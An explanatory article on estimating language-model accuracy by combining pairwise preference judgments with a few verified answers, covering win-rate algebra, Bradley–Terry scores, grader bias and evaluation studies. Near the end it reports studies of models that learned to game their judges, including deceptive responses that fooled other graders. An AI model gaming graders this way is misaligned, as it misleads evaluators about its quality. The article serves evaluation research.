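# Using pairwise preference judgments to estimate how often a model's answers are correct

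## The problem: correct answers are expensive to verify and comparisons are cheap

Accuracy is the probability that a system's answer to a question is correct. Evaluators usually estimate a language model's accuracy by asking it a set of questions, checking every answer and reporting the share that is correct. Checking is trivial for a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, but a new mathematical proof can take several specialists days to check. A pairwise preference judgment, or *comparison*, takes far less work. A *grader*, who may be a person or another model, looks at two answers to the same question and picks the one that seems better or more likely correct. A single comparison doesn't establish that either answer is correct, but if a grader favors correct answers even somewhat more often than wrong ones, the comparisons carry information about accuracy. Statisticians can combine them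 with a small number of properly checked answers to get a more precise estimate than the checked answers give alone, although using the comparisons badly can produce an estimate that is very precise but wrong.

### Accuracy, sampling error and bias

Call the model under evaluation the *target model*, and let C equal 1 when its answer is correct and 0 when it is not. Its accuracy is

θ = E[C],

the average of C over all the questions in the population of interest, and over the model's own randomness, since the same model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. On that view θ describes the pool, and the test is only a way of finding out about it.

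An answer counts as *verified* once someone has established whether it is correct by whatever costly method serves as ground truth. Given n verified answers to independently drawn questions, the natural estimate of θ is the fraction correct. Over many hypothetical tests this fraction averages out to θ, but on any one test the luck of the draw pushes it up or down. The typical size of that push is the standard error:

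SE = √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

The evaluator does not know θ, of course, and puts the observed fraction in its place. With a reasonably large n, an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate contains the true value about 95% of the time. Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many verified answers. For a model whose true accuracy is 70%, the formula gives:

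| Verified answers (n) | One answer moves the score by | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 14.5 points | ± 28 points |
| 30 | 3.3 points | 8.4 points | ± 16 points |
| 198 | 0.5 points | 3.3 points | ± 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1.4 points | ± 2.8 points |

In the top rows, the formula starts to become unreliable. If a model answers every question on a 20-question test correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, which is absurd. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for computing error bars, points out that a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions.

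Bias is the other kind of error, and adding more questions makes the estimate more precise without removing it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes some mundane cases that the research group found while running open models through different hosting companies. Some hosts cut responses off before the model had finished, and the test scored the incomplete responses. One host never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

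### Two unstable scores

*Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two examples of unreliable scores to explain why its estimator adds comparisons to verified answers. One is AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where each answer changes the score by 3.3 points. A 10-point gap between two models is a difference of only three problems, which can easily be due to chance.

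The other example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Dong and colleagues list four scores for one open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B: 65.2% from the developer, 59.09% from their own run, 55.7% from Epoch AI and 40.2% from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. They attribute the differences to the randomness of model outputs and the small size of benchmarks.

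Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 25-point spread. With 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The gap between the top and bottom scores is five times that. If the four evaluators all used the same 198 questions, luck in the choice of questions cannot have contributed. The 55.7% and 59.09% scores agree well enough, and the 65.2% could be a lucky run. The 40.2% almost certainly reflects something systematic, such as a different prompt, a limit on response length or an error in extracting the final answer. Scores on this test ordinarily differ much less. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models, seven of them reported by the developers, with its own independent runs, and every gap was under three points. The difference between noise and systematic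 error matters because comparisons can cancel part of the noise in a score but cannot repair a run that cut the answers short.

Both tests now have little room left to separate the best models. Artificial Analysis lists top scores of 96.3% on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page and 99.0% on its *AIME 2025 Benchmark* page. Some of the harder tests that still separate models are small too. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved two (3%).

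### What makes ground truth costly

Mathematics shows most clearly how much work it takes to verify an answer. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems whose solutions nobody has published. For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) recruited 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions, brought them together at Harvard for two days and gave every solution to at least two of them. This was fast compared with the half a year or more that reviewing a typical proof takes, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The referees repeatedly found solutions that worked through routine steps in detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. To check such a proof, a reader has to attempt the missing steps and see whether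 they can be done.

Meanwhile, answers keep getting cheaper to produce. In its third round, First Proof (2026) paid $36 for GPT-6 Astra to attempt all ten problems, and it got seven right. Grading the five systems in the test again took thirty experts two days. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in a single day, each of which took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The rest needed human readers, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Lean removes most of the checking work where a formal proof exists, but *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) predicts that people and models will keep grading most proofs in ordinary prose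 until formal tools cover the breadth of research mathematics.

In the laboratory sciences, answers are expensive to verify because doing so takes an experiment. A chemist has to make a proposed compound to find out whether it binds to its target. Other questions have very few competent judges. On GPQA Diamond, experts with doctorates get 65% right and skilled non-experts with web access get 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The test is easy to score only because specialists wrote the answer key in advance.

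### Why judging can be easier than solving

For many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one, a difference researchers call the generation–verification gap. For example, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

Comparing two solutions can take even less work than verifying one. If the solutions match until they diverge at one line, the grader only needs to examine that line. A grader who finds a fatal error in one solution may reasonably prefer the other without checking all of it. The grader also doesn't need a rating scale. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) note in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, which is mostly about image quality, that people who give numerical ratings need careful training, and that their scales still vary from person to person and day to day.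 Choosing between two images avoids that problem, is faster, and suits people without expertise.

Whether any of this holds for a given grader and kind of question has to be tested. Dong and colleagues build on the observation that a model that fails to solve a difficult problem can often still pick the better of two solutions. That seems plausible when the error is an arithmetic slip, but much less plausible when the flaw is in a step that the grader could not have carried out either. The First Proof referees found that flaws tend to be in such steps.

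The evidence from model graders is mixed. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging* found that a cheap model can grade olympiad proofs as pass or fail, but the model was given a reference solution. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) also relies on a reference solution and a marking scheme, and acknowledges that reviewers of new theorems have neither. On research-level problems, *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that a purpose-built grading pipeline raised agreement with human evaluators, on code used in proofs, from 54.2% to 63.3%, whereas a coin toss would agree with a pass-or-fail verdict 50% of the time. These studies had models grade one proof at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about comparisons. Picking the better of two proofs may well be easier, but it may also just reward the better-written one, since graders have preferences unrelated to correctness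 and a comparison records those too.

### Three uses, and which of them need an unbiased grader

How much such tastes matter depends on what the evaluator does with the comparisons.

Some evaluators use comparisons in place of ground truth. Artificial Analysis rates models on GDPval-AA, a collection of work tasks from 44 occupations, by blind pairwise comparison. To estimate correctness from such data, an evaluator needs a grader that is unbiased or biased by a known amount, and measuring that bias requires verified answers. If the grader prefers long answers, for example, a model that writes long answers will look more accurate than it is, and collecting more comparisons will only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

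Adding comparisons to a few verified answers is much safer. The estimate still rests on the verified answers, and the comparisons cancel some of its random error. For example, if the comparisons suggest that the verified questions happened to be easy for the target model, the evaluator lowers the estimate. The grader can be biased, because the verified answers also show how closely the comparisons track correctness. If the verified questions are a random sample from the right population, a poor grader wastes money but leaves the estimate about as noisy as before. The verified answers are indispensable, however. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to split a budget between true labels and cheaper preferences. It finds that when the share of true labels becomes negligible, the estimator is inconsistent, meaning that it no longer settles on the right value however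 much data is collected.

Evaluators can also use comparisons to choose which answers to verify. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a related method that uses automated error-finding instead of comparisons to filter out invalid solutions, so that scarce experts see mainly promising ones. Selecting answers this way is sensible for finding correct ones, but it can give a misleading estimate of accuracy. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are correct, and a grader's 50 favorites include 30 of the correct ones. An evaluator who verifies only the favorites will report 60% accuracy instead of 40%.

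The evaluator can correct for this by giving every answer a known chance of being verified and weighting each correct answer found by the inverse of that chance. Suppose the evaluator verifies each favorite with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.2, which keeps the expected number of verifications at 50. On average, this finds 24 correct favorites and 2 correct others. Weighted by 1/0.8 and 1/0.2, they come to 30 + 10 = 40, the true number of correct answers. The grader's bias does not change this estimate on average, but worse judgment makes it noisier, because more of the total then comes from the few correct answers with a weight of 5.

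### Win rates and Bradley–Terry scores

The simplest summary of a batch of comparisons is the *win rate*, the share that one model's answers win against another's. With many models, and with some pairs that never met, a table of win rates becomes hard to read. The usual remedy is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each competitor a strength s and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

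Equal strengths give 50%. Turned around, the formula makes the difference in strength the logarithm of the odds of winning. (An older model by Thurstone, from 1927, uses the normal curve instead. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk consider the differences minor.)

Suppose model A wins 75 of 100 comparisons against model B, and B wins 60 of 100 against model C. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so s_A − s_B = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and s_B − s_C = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Setting C's strength to 0 puts B at 0.41 and A at 1.50. These strengths imply odds of 4.5 to 1 for A against C, a win rate of about 82%, even though the two were never compared directly. Elo ratings, used in chess and on AI leaderboards, express the same strengths on a larger scale, where A leads B by 191 points. With more data than this, the strengths cannot match every win rate exactly, so the fitting software uses the values that make the observed results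 most probable.

That 82% depends on the assumption that a single number can describe each model's strength. If graders prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because the models are good at different things, no set of strengths can reproduce the pattern. Lopsided pairs are also a problem. When A wins all 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in strength is infinite, so Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise comparing items close enough in quality for graders to disagree about them.

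The formula also uses only the differences between strengths. Adding 5 to every strength does not change any predicted win rate, so a strength of 1.50 does not correspond to any particular value of θ.

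## What comparisons alone reveal about correctness

A model can win a comparison because its answer is correct and the other model's is wrong. It can also win when both answers are correct, or both are wrong, and the grader prefers its answer. Every win rate combines these two kinds of win, and a little algebra separates them. Comparisons without verified answers can often show which of two models is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is.

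### From accuracy to win rate

Suppose models A and B answer the same questions and a grader picks a winner each time. A pair of answers is *discriminative* when exactly one of them is correct, and *non-discriminative* when both are correct or both are wrong. The grader's *pairwise accuracy*, a, is how often it prefers the correct answer in a discriminative pair. Its *preference on ties*, b, is how often it prefers A's answer in a non-discriminative pair, so b = 0.5 means it favors neither model in those pairs.

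| Case | Share of pairs | Chance that A wins | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | p_both | b | 0.45 |
| Only A correct | p_A | a | 0.25 |
| Only B correct | p_B | 1 − a | 0.15 |
| Both wrong | p_neither | b | 0.15 |

In the example, A is right 70% of the time (0.45 + 0.25) and B is right 60% of the time (0.45 + 0.15). Let t be the share of non-discriminative pairs, p_both + p_neither, which is 0.60 in the example. Multiplying each share by A's chance of winning and adding up the rows gives A's win rate:

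W = a·p_A + (1 − a)·p_B + b·t.

The shares p_A, p_B and t sum to 1, so half of their sum is 1/2. Subtracting that from both sides leaves

W − 1/2 = (a − 1/2)(p_A − p_B) + (b − 1/2)t.

The questions that both models get right count equally toward both accuracies, so p_A − p_B is just θ_A − θ_B. Therefore

W − 1/2 = (a − 1/2)(θ_A − θ_B) + (b − 1/2)t.

The first term is the gap in accuracy multiplied by a − 1/2, which is at most one half. The second term depends only on the grader's bias and how often that bias decides the outcome.

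*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) similarly splits the accuracy of a reward model (a model that scores answers) into how well it orders answers of different quality and how often it gives equal scores to answers of equal quality. A grader who has to pick a winner can't give equal scores, so on non-discriminative pairs all that matters is which answer the grader tends to favor.

Now suppose that the grader in the example has a pairwise accuracy of 0.85. If it has no tilt, A's win rate is

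0.5 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.535.

A ten-point lead in accuracy has become a lead of 3.5 points over an even split. That is small, but it is enough to rank the models correctly, and about 800 independent comparisons would separate it from a coin toss at the usual 95% level. Suppose instead that the grader slightly prefers B's style and picks A in only 44% of the non-discriminative pairs. Then

W = 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.10 − 0.06 × 0.60 = 0.499,

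and B comes out ahead. The grader is exactly as good at recognizing correct answers as before. The order reverses because 60% of the pairs give it nothing to recognize, and a slight preference over 60% of the pairs outweighs strong judgment applied to a ten-point difference. The tipping point is b ≈ 0.442. Below that, more comparisons only make the wrong order more certain.

### Why comparisons cannot give the level

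Two much worse models, with accuracies of 0.20 and 0.10, still have a gap of 0.10, so an untilted grader with a = 0.85 again produces a win rate of 0.535. The share of non-discriminative pairs, t, has to be higher now, at least 0.70, because models that are so rarely right can't often differ in correctness, but t drops out of the formula when b = 0.5. An evaluator who sees only the comparisons therefore cannot tell a pair of fairly good models from a pair of bad ones.

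Knowing a, b and t exactly would not determine either model's accuracy. If some of the questions in the table that both models got right became questions that both got wrong, the discriminative pairs would not change and t would still be 0.60. The win rate would also stay the same, as long as the grader prefers A at the same rate on both kinds of tie. A's accuracy could therefore be anything from 0.25 to 0.85, with B's always ten percentage points lower.

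The size of the gap is uncertain too, unless the evaluator knows the grader's pairwise accuracy, a. A win rate of 0.535 from an untilted grader could mean a 10-point gap and a = 0.85, or a 35-point gap and a = 0.60. Since a cannot exceed 1, the gap must be at least 7 points. The win rate alone cannot narrow the range further, and even this bound assumes b = 0.5. Adding more models helps a little. If the same untilted grader compares A with B and B with C, and A's win rate against B exceeds 0.5 by twice as much as B's win rate against C, then the accuracy gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C. The comparisons show the relative sizes of the gaps, but not their actual sizes or how accurate any of the models is.

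There is a neat way to see why the level disappears. The Rasch model, which psychologists use to analyze exams, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and makes the odds of a correct answer depend on ability minus difficulty. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) explains what happens when exactly one of two test-takers passes. Write λ for ability and δ for difficulty. The odds that test-taker i was the one who passed are

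e^(λ_i − δ) / e^(λ_j − δ) = e^(λ_i − λ_j),

provided that, for a given question, one test-taker's luck does not affect the other's. The difficulty cancels, and what is left is the Bradley–Terry formula. This gives a good reason to expect Bradley–Terry scores to track ability, at least among discriminative pairs with a reliable grader. It also means that the same two models would have the same odds on an easy exam and on a brutal one, although their accuracies would be very different.

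The absolute numbers on a leaderboard built from comparisons are therefore set by convention. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) scales the strengths so that each one equals the competitor's odds of beating an average opponent. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) sets the average rating to 1,000 in its analysis of votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare chatbots. An average model would get 1,000 there whether it answered 90% of questions correctly or 9%.

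Graders that mark answers one at a time, as right or wrong, run into the same limit. Let q₁ be the chance that such a grader accepts a correct answer and q₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the share of answers that it accepts as

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

which equals θ for every model only if the grader is perfect. If q₁ and q₀ are the same for every model, though, p rises steadily with θ as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, proved that rankings are then recoverable without any verified answers, while levels generally are not. They also proved that on a scale with three or more grades, such as partial credit for proofs, even the ranking of average scores may be unrecoverable. To get the level, somebody has to verify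 some answers.

### The assumption about a

The value of b can differ from question to question because the formula uses only its average over the non-discriminative pairs. If the grader prefers whichever answer comes first, and A's answer always comes first, b includes that preference. Shuffling the order removes it.

The real assumption is that a does not depend on which model is right. Suppose that the grader prefers A's answer with probability a_A when only A is correct, and B's with probability a_B when only B is correct. Let ā be the average of the two and d half of the difference, (a_A − a_B)/2. The formula becomes

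W − 1/2 = (ā − 1/2)(θ_A − θ_B) + d(1 − t) + (b − 1/2)t.

The new term is a second tilt, which acts on the discriminative pairs. In the example, even with no tilt on ties, setting a_A = 0.80 and a_B = 0.90 would lower A's win rate from 0.535 to 0.515, and setting them to 0.76 and 0.94 would reverse the order of the two models.

Differences like these are plausible when the grader is a model that makes some of the same errors as the target models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models' own answers to mark other models' work. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same answer itself. In a comparison, such a grader may well prefer a related model's wrong answer to a correct one from an unrelated model.

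The formula also compares the models only on the questions the grader saw. If people bring their own questions, as on public arenas, the win rate reflects accuracy on those questions, which may not be the ones the evaluator cares about.

### Testing the rankings against answer keys

Algebra cannot show how large the tilts are in practice or whether they usually favor the better or the worse model. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) investigated this on five benchmarks with answer keys. They ranked the same models twice, once by accuracy and once by comparisons from a grader that had no access to the key.

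| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Comparisons | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 492 | 12 | 30,000 | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 126 | 10 | 5,000 | 8.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,318 | 27 | 100,000 | 7.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (17 mostly reasoning tasks) | 4,583 | 13 | 115,000 | 7.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 500 | 11 | 10,000 | 20% |

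Some of these tests are multiple-choice, and a single-letter answer has no style that could bias a grader. Remeli and Hardt therefore removed the answer options, kept only questions that still made sense without them, and had the models write out their answers. But for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the accuracy ranking still came from the multiple-choice version. If the two formats favor different models, the reported agreement is too low.

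The main grader was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The others were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and o3, Microsoft's phi-4 and Google's gemma-3-27b-it. The grader was told that either answer might be wrong and then asked, "which answer are you more confident in that it answers the question correctly?" This question is narrower than asking which answer people prefer, as public arenas do, and that probably helps.

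Remeli and Hardt used the grader's choices to fit a Bradley–Terry strength to each model. They then used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the ranking by strength agreed with the ranking by accuracy. Kendall's τ is the number of model pairs that the two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. A τ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2.

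On every benchmark except SimpleQA, only 6–9% of the model pairs were ranked in the wrong order, and Spearman's rank correlation was above 0.9. The scores also rose roughly in line with accuracy, with an average linear correlation of 0.88. Bradley–Terry did little better than plain win rates, with τ averaging 0.79 and 0.77 respectively across the benchmarks. The grader also didn't need to judge every possible pair, since on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard it judged only 20–30% of them.

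These are good results, but the models were very unequal. The initial list ran from Qwen3 0.6B, which is small enough for a phone, to Claude Opus 4, and accuracy on SimpleQA ranged from about 4% to 54%. With gaps that large, the first term of the formula can outweigh a good deal of bias. Kendall's τ also gives all mistakes equal weight. Remeli and Hardt point out that in a ranking of ten models, putting the best one sixth lowers τ by the same amount as swapping five pairs of neighbors. The difference would matter a lot to an evaluator who wants to know which model is best.

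### Graders that could not answer the questions themselves

SimpleQA is the most interesting of the five benchmarks because gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of its questions correctly, and comparisons would be most useful when the judge can rarely answer the questions itself. Its comparisons still put just 20% of the model pairs in the wrong order. When Remeli and Hardt had it mark the same models' answers one at a time as correct or incorrect, it put 38.2% of the pairs in the wrong order.

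The table shows Kendall's τ for all five graders, first on SimpleQA and then averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Grader | Its own accuracy on SimpleQA | SimpleQA, comparisons | SimpleQA, direct grading | Average, comparisons | Average, direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
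| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

(A τ of 0.56 corresponds to 22% of pairs in the wrong order, not 20%. With 11 models there are 55 pairs, so the discrepancy is a single pair.)

A strong grader does slightly better with direct grading. If o3 knows the answer, it can mark each response on its own, and comparing two responses adds nothing. Comparisons did better for three of the four weak graders. This may be because, in the formula for direct grading, a weak grader's q₁ and q₀ sum to only a little more than 1, so the share of answers it accepts barely depends on accuracy. Small differences in how leniently it treats different models can then affect that share more than accuracy does. Comparisons remove the effect of general leniency because a grader inclined to accept both answers still has to choose one.

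The exception, gemma-3-27b-it, marked 91.3% of attempted answers as correct, although none of the models under test was right much more than half the time. It still ranked the models fairly well, marking 7.6–21.6% of answers from the three least accurate models as incorrect, but only 1.2–2.2% of answers from the three most accurate. Those rejection rates were far too low, since even the three most accurate models were right only 45–54% of the time.

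Phi-4's failure is weaker evidence for comparisons than it looks. When a model declined to answer, phi-4 was supposed to record a non-attempt, but it marked 76.7% of these responses as incorrect. This lowered the Claude models, which often decline, in a ranking by accuracy on attempted questions. Remeli and Hardt had already removed pairs with a non-answer from the comparisons, so phi-4 did not have to handle them there. Even with that advantage, its comparisons gave a τ of only 0.16, not much better than a random order. Comparisons plausibly have an advantage when graders are weak, but the evidence on the hardest benchmark comes from only four graders and 11 models.

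### The signal in uninformative pairs

About 58% of the comparisons in the study were non-discriminative, close to the 60% in the worked example. Remeli and Hardt refitted the rankings separately on each kind of comparison. Agreement usually improved when they used only discriminative comparisons. The share of model pairs in the wrong order fell from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Agreement got worse on SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond, which had only 3,061 and 1,956 discriminative comparisons, probably too few.

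In the other half of the experiment, the rankings were fitted only to pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, and they still agreed with accuracy fairly well. Kendall's τ fell from 0.80 to 0.68, which means 16% of model pairs came out in the wrong order. Correctness cannot have decided any of these comparisons, so the first term of the formula is gone and the ranking comes entirely from b. The grader therefore did have tilts, and they mostly favored the more accurate model.

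One cause is a failure that Remeli and Hardt call *echo*, in which a model keeps writing after its final answer. It may repeat the last sentence over and over, or invent a new question in the same format and answer that too. They used gpt-oss-120b to detect echo and found it in 65% of the answers on BIG-Bench Hard. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3 0.6B. In 46.7% of the non-discriminative pairs, exactly one of the two answers had echo. Answers with echo were less likely to be correct and less likely to win.

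That correlation alone does not show that echo affects the grader, since weaker models might lose for other reasons. To find out, Remeli and Hardt took 500 non-discriminative pairs in which neither answer had echo and added it artificially, by appending the question and answer three more times. With the original answers, o3 chose answer A 65% of the time. With echo added to A, that fell to 29%, and with echo added to B it rose to 81%. The difference between the two conditions was 52 points, with a 95% interval from 46 to 57. (The starting figure of 65% is curious. Without a tilt it should be about 50%, unless A more often came from the better model. A preference for one position could produce it.)

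On discriminative pairs, the effect nearly vanished, and chance could explain the remaining 7-point difference. Remeli and Hardt conclude that o3 relies on correctness when it can. But they had only 108 such pairs, and the interval runs from a 21-point effect against the echoing answer to a 6-point effect in its favor. Echo clearly matters much less when one answer is wrong, but it may still matter somewhat.

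### Correcting for style

Graders may reward an answer's appearance, so Remeli and Hardt tried to correct for it. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry model for the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and another for whether an answer came from the grader's own model family. The fit then estimates each model's strength after accounting for these features. The corrections brought modest improvements on a few benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro, but otherwise hardly changed the rankings.

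This does not mean that the graders were free of bias. The results on non-discriminative pairs rule that out. A better explanation is that much of the bias was harmless to the ranking. Suppose that the tilt between two models has a part proportional to their gap in accuracy and a part, e, unrelated to it:

b − 1/2 = c(θ_A − θ_B) + e.

Putting this into the win-rate formula gives

W − 1/2 = (a − 1/2 + ct)(θ_A − θ_B) + et.

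If better models also write in ways that graders like, c is positive, and the bias widens the better model's lead. Only e can then reverse the models' ranking. A style correction removes some of both c and e, so it can discard useful signal along with the distortion.

Even a bias toward the better model distorts estimates of the gap's size based on the win rate. If b = 0.53 in favor of the better model, A, in the worked example, A's win rate rises to 0.553, and an evaluator who assumes the grader is unbiased will infer a gap of 15 points instead of 10.

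### When the ranking fails

A tilt unrelated to correctness matters most when two models are close in accuracy. The comparisons rank the models correctly only if the gap in accuracy exceeds (1/2 − b)t / (a − 1/2), and collecting more comparisons does not lower that threshold. *Decision Models* (2026) gives the four counts for every pair of 11 model configurations that answered the same 1,000 cases. In one pair, both configurations were right on 938 cases and both were wrong on 35. The first alone was right on 21 and the second alone on 6, a gap of 1.5 points. A grader with a = 0.85 would reverse their order if b fell below about 0.495, and detecting a tilt that small would take tens of thousands of non-discriminative comparisons. For another pair, with a gap of 16.3 points, b would have to fall below 0.43 to reverse the order.

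Remeli and Hardt's main results exclude the pairs of models closest in accuracy. Besides dropping models whose answers were often unreadable or whose accuracy was near the floor, they removed models until every remaining pair differed by at least one point of accuracy. This step removed 22% of the models on average. They checked its effect on GSM8K, where it had removed the most. Restoring the models raised the number from 27 to 41 and lowered τ only from 0.85 to 0.82. The small drop suggests that the ranking as a whole holds up, but probably few of the 820 pairs among the 41 models are within a point of each other. The check is therefore weak evidence about whether comparisons can order two nearly tied models, which evaluators often need to do.

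Some evidence suggests that comparisons rank models poorly by accuracy. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) simulated three models that answered at random. All three had the same accuracy, but the Bradley–Terry ranking consistently favored one of them, which they attributed to its having more comparisons. They derived the comparisons from answer keys, so grader bias did not affect the result. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites work on text ranking which found that real graders disagree mostly on pairs of similar quality. Most of a ranking therefore stays stable when the grader changes, but the order of neighbors is uncertain.

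Rankings also fail when style has little to do with skill. Echo was a helpful cue because weak models echo more. If every model stops cleanly, as GPT-4o did, that cue is gone, and the remaining differences in style may reflect a developer's taste more than the quality of the answers. In the Compar:IA data, adjusting for length, formatting and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks, so style affects that ranking a good deal, but it is less clear whether it misleads. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.75 with GPQA Diamond scores, and that the fully adjusted ranking did no better, at 0.66. They conclude that we cannot tell from the votes alone whether the adjustment removes bias or a real sign of quality.

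Human votes can also rank models by something other than the skill in question. In *RSI Arena* (2026), 795 votes on ten models produced ratings with a rank correlation of 0.77 with GPQA scores, but only 0.10 with AIME 2026 and −0.30 with HMMT, which are both mathematics competitions. The typical length of a model's answers predicted its rating as well as GPQA did, at 0.78. Ten models are too few to read much into any single figure, and a voter who asks a chatbot for advice is not testing its competition mathematics. Still, these ratings would have been a very poor ranking of the models' mathematical accuracy.

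The most serious failures come from models trained to win comparisons. This training can raise b without changing θ, which breaks any link between style and skill. Suppose that A is ten points less accurate than B, with a = 0.85 and t = 0.60 as before, but its training lets it win 90% of the ties. Its win rate is then 0.5 − 0.035 + 0.24 = 0.705, and almost anyone who saw only that figure would assume A was the better model.

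Several experiments have produced this kind of gap between being preferred and being correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. In a preliminary test, they showed the judge two solutions at a time and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a wrong solution would be less convincing next to a correct one. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed solutions one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same problem with direct grading. Training on school mathematics raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%.

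The effect can carry over to graders that played no part in the training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against one judge, and it learned to write deceptive responses that also fooled other judges. On a public creative-writing benchmark with a different judge, it beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models. The judges' preferences were no longer a guide to quality, though this is not direct evidence about accuracy because creative writing has no answer key. Developers have a reason to optimize for what graders prefer even when they don't train on a particular grader's verdicts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that participants may optimize for a leaderboard's metric instead of for usefulness.

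Remeli and Hardt did not test models that had been optimized to win comparisons, which they list as an open problem. They also leave open whether their results extend beyond questions with answer keys, and whether a signal that is easier to collect, such as how consistently a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, would rank models just as well. A ranking also cannot show what they call "collective incompetence", because one model comes first even if every model fails nearly every question.

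## Collecting comparisons that carry information about correctness

A comparison helps estimate the target model's accuracy only if the target's answer wins more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The size of that difference depends on which answer the evaluator uses as the opponent, what they ask, whom they ask and how many times.

### Choosing the opponent

Suppose that the grader has no tilt on ties, so b = 0.5. Let φ₁ be how often the opponent is right on questions the target gets right, and φ₀ how often it is right on questions the target gets wrong. A correct answer from the target beats a wrong opponent with probability a and a correct one half the time. A wrong answer beats a wrong opponent half the time and a correct one with probability 1 − a. Weighting these by φ₁ and φ₀ and subtracting gives

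P(win | right) − P(win | wrong) = (a − 1/2)(1 − φ₁ + φ₀).

The opponent's overall accuracy drops out. What matters is whether it succeeds and fails on the same questions as the target. If it always does, then φ₁ = 1 and φ₀ = 0, and the comparisons carry no information. With a = 0.85 and a target that is right 70% of the time, the options look like this:

| Opponent | φ₁ | φ₀ | Target wins when right | Target wins when wrong | Difference |
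|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model (model B from the earlier example) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 30 points |
| The target's own second answer, if it repeats 90% of its successes | 0.90 | 0.23 | 53.5% | 41.8% | 12 points |
| An answer known to be correct | 1 | 1 | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
| An answer known to be wrong | 0 | 0 | 85% | 50% | 35 points |

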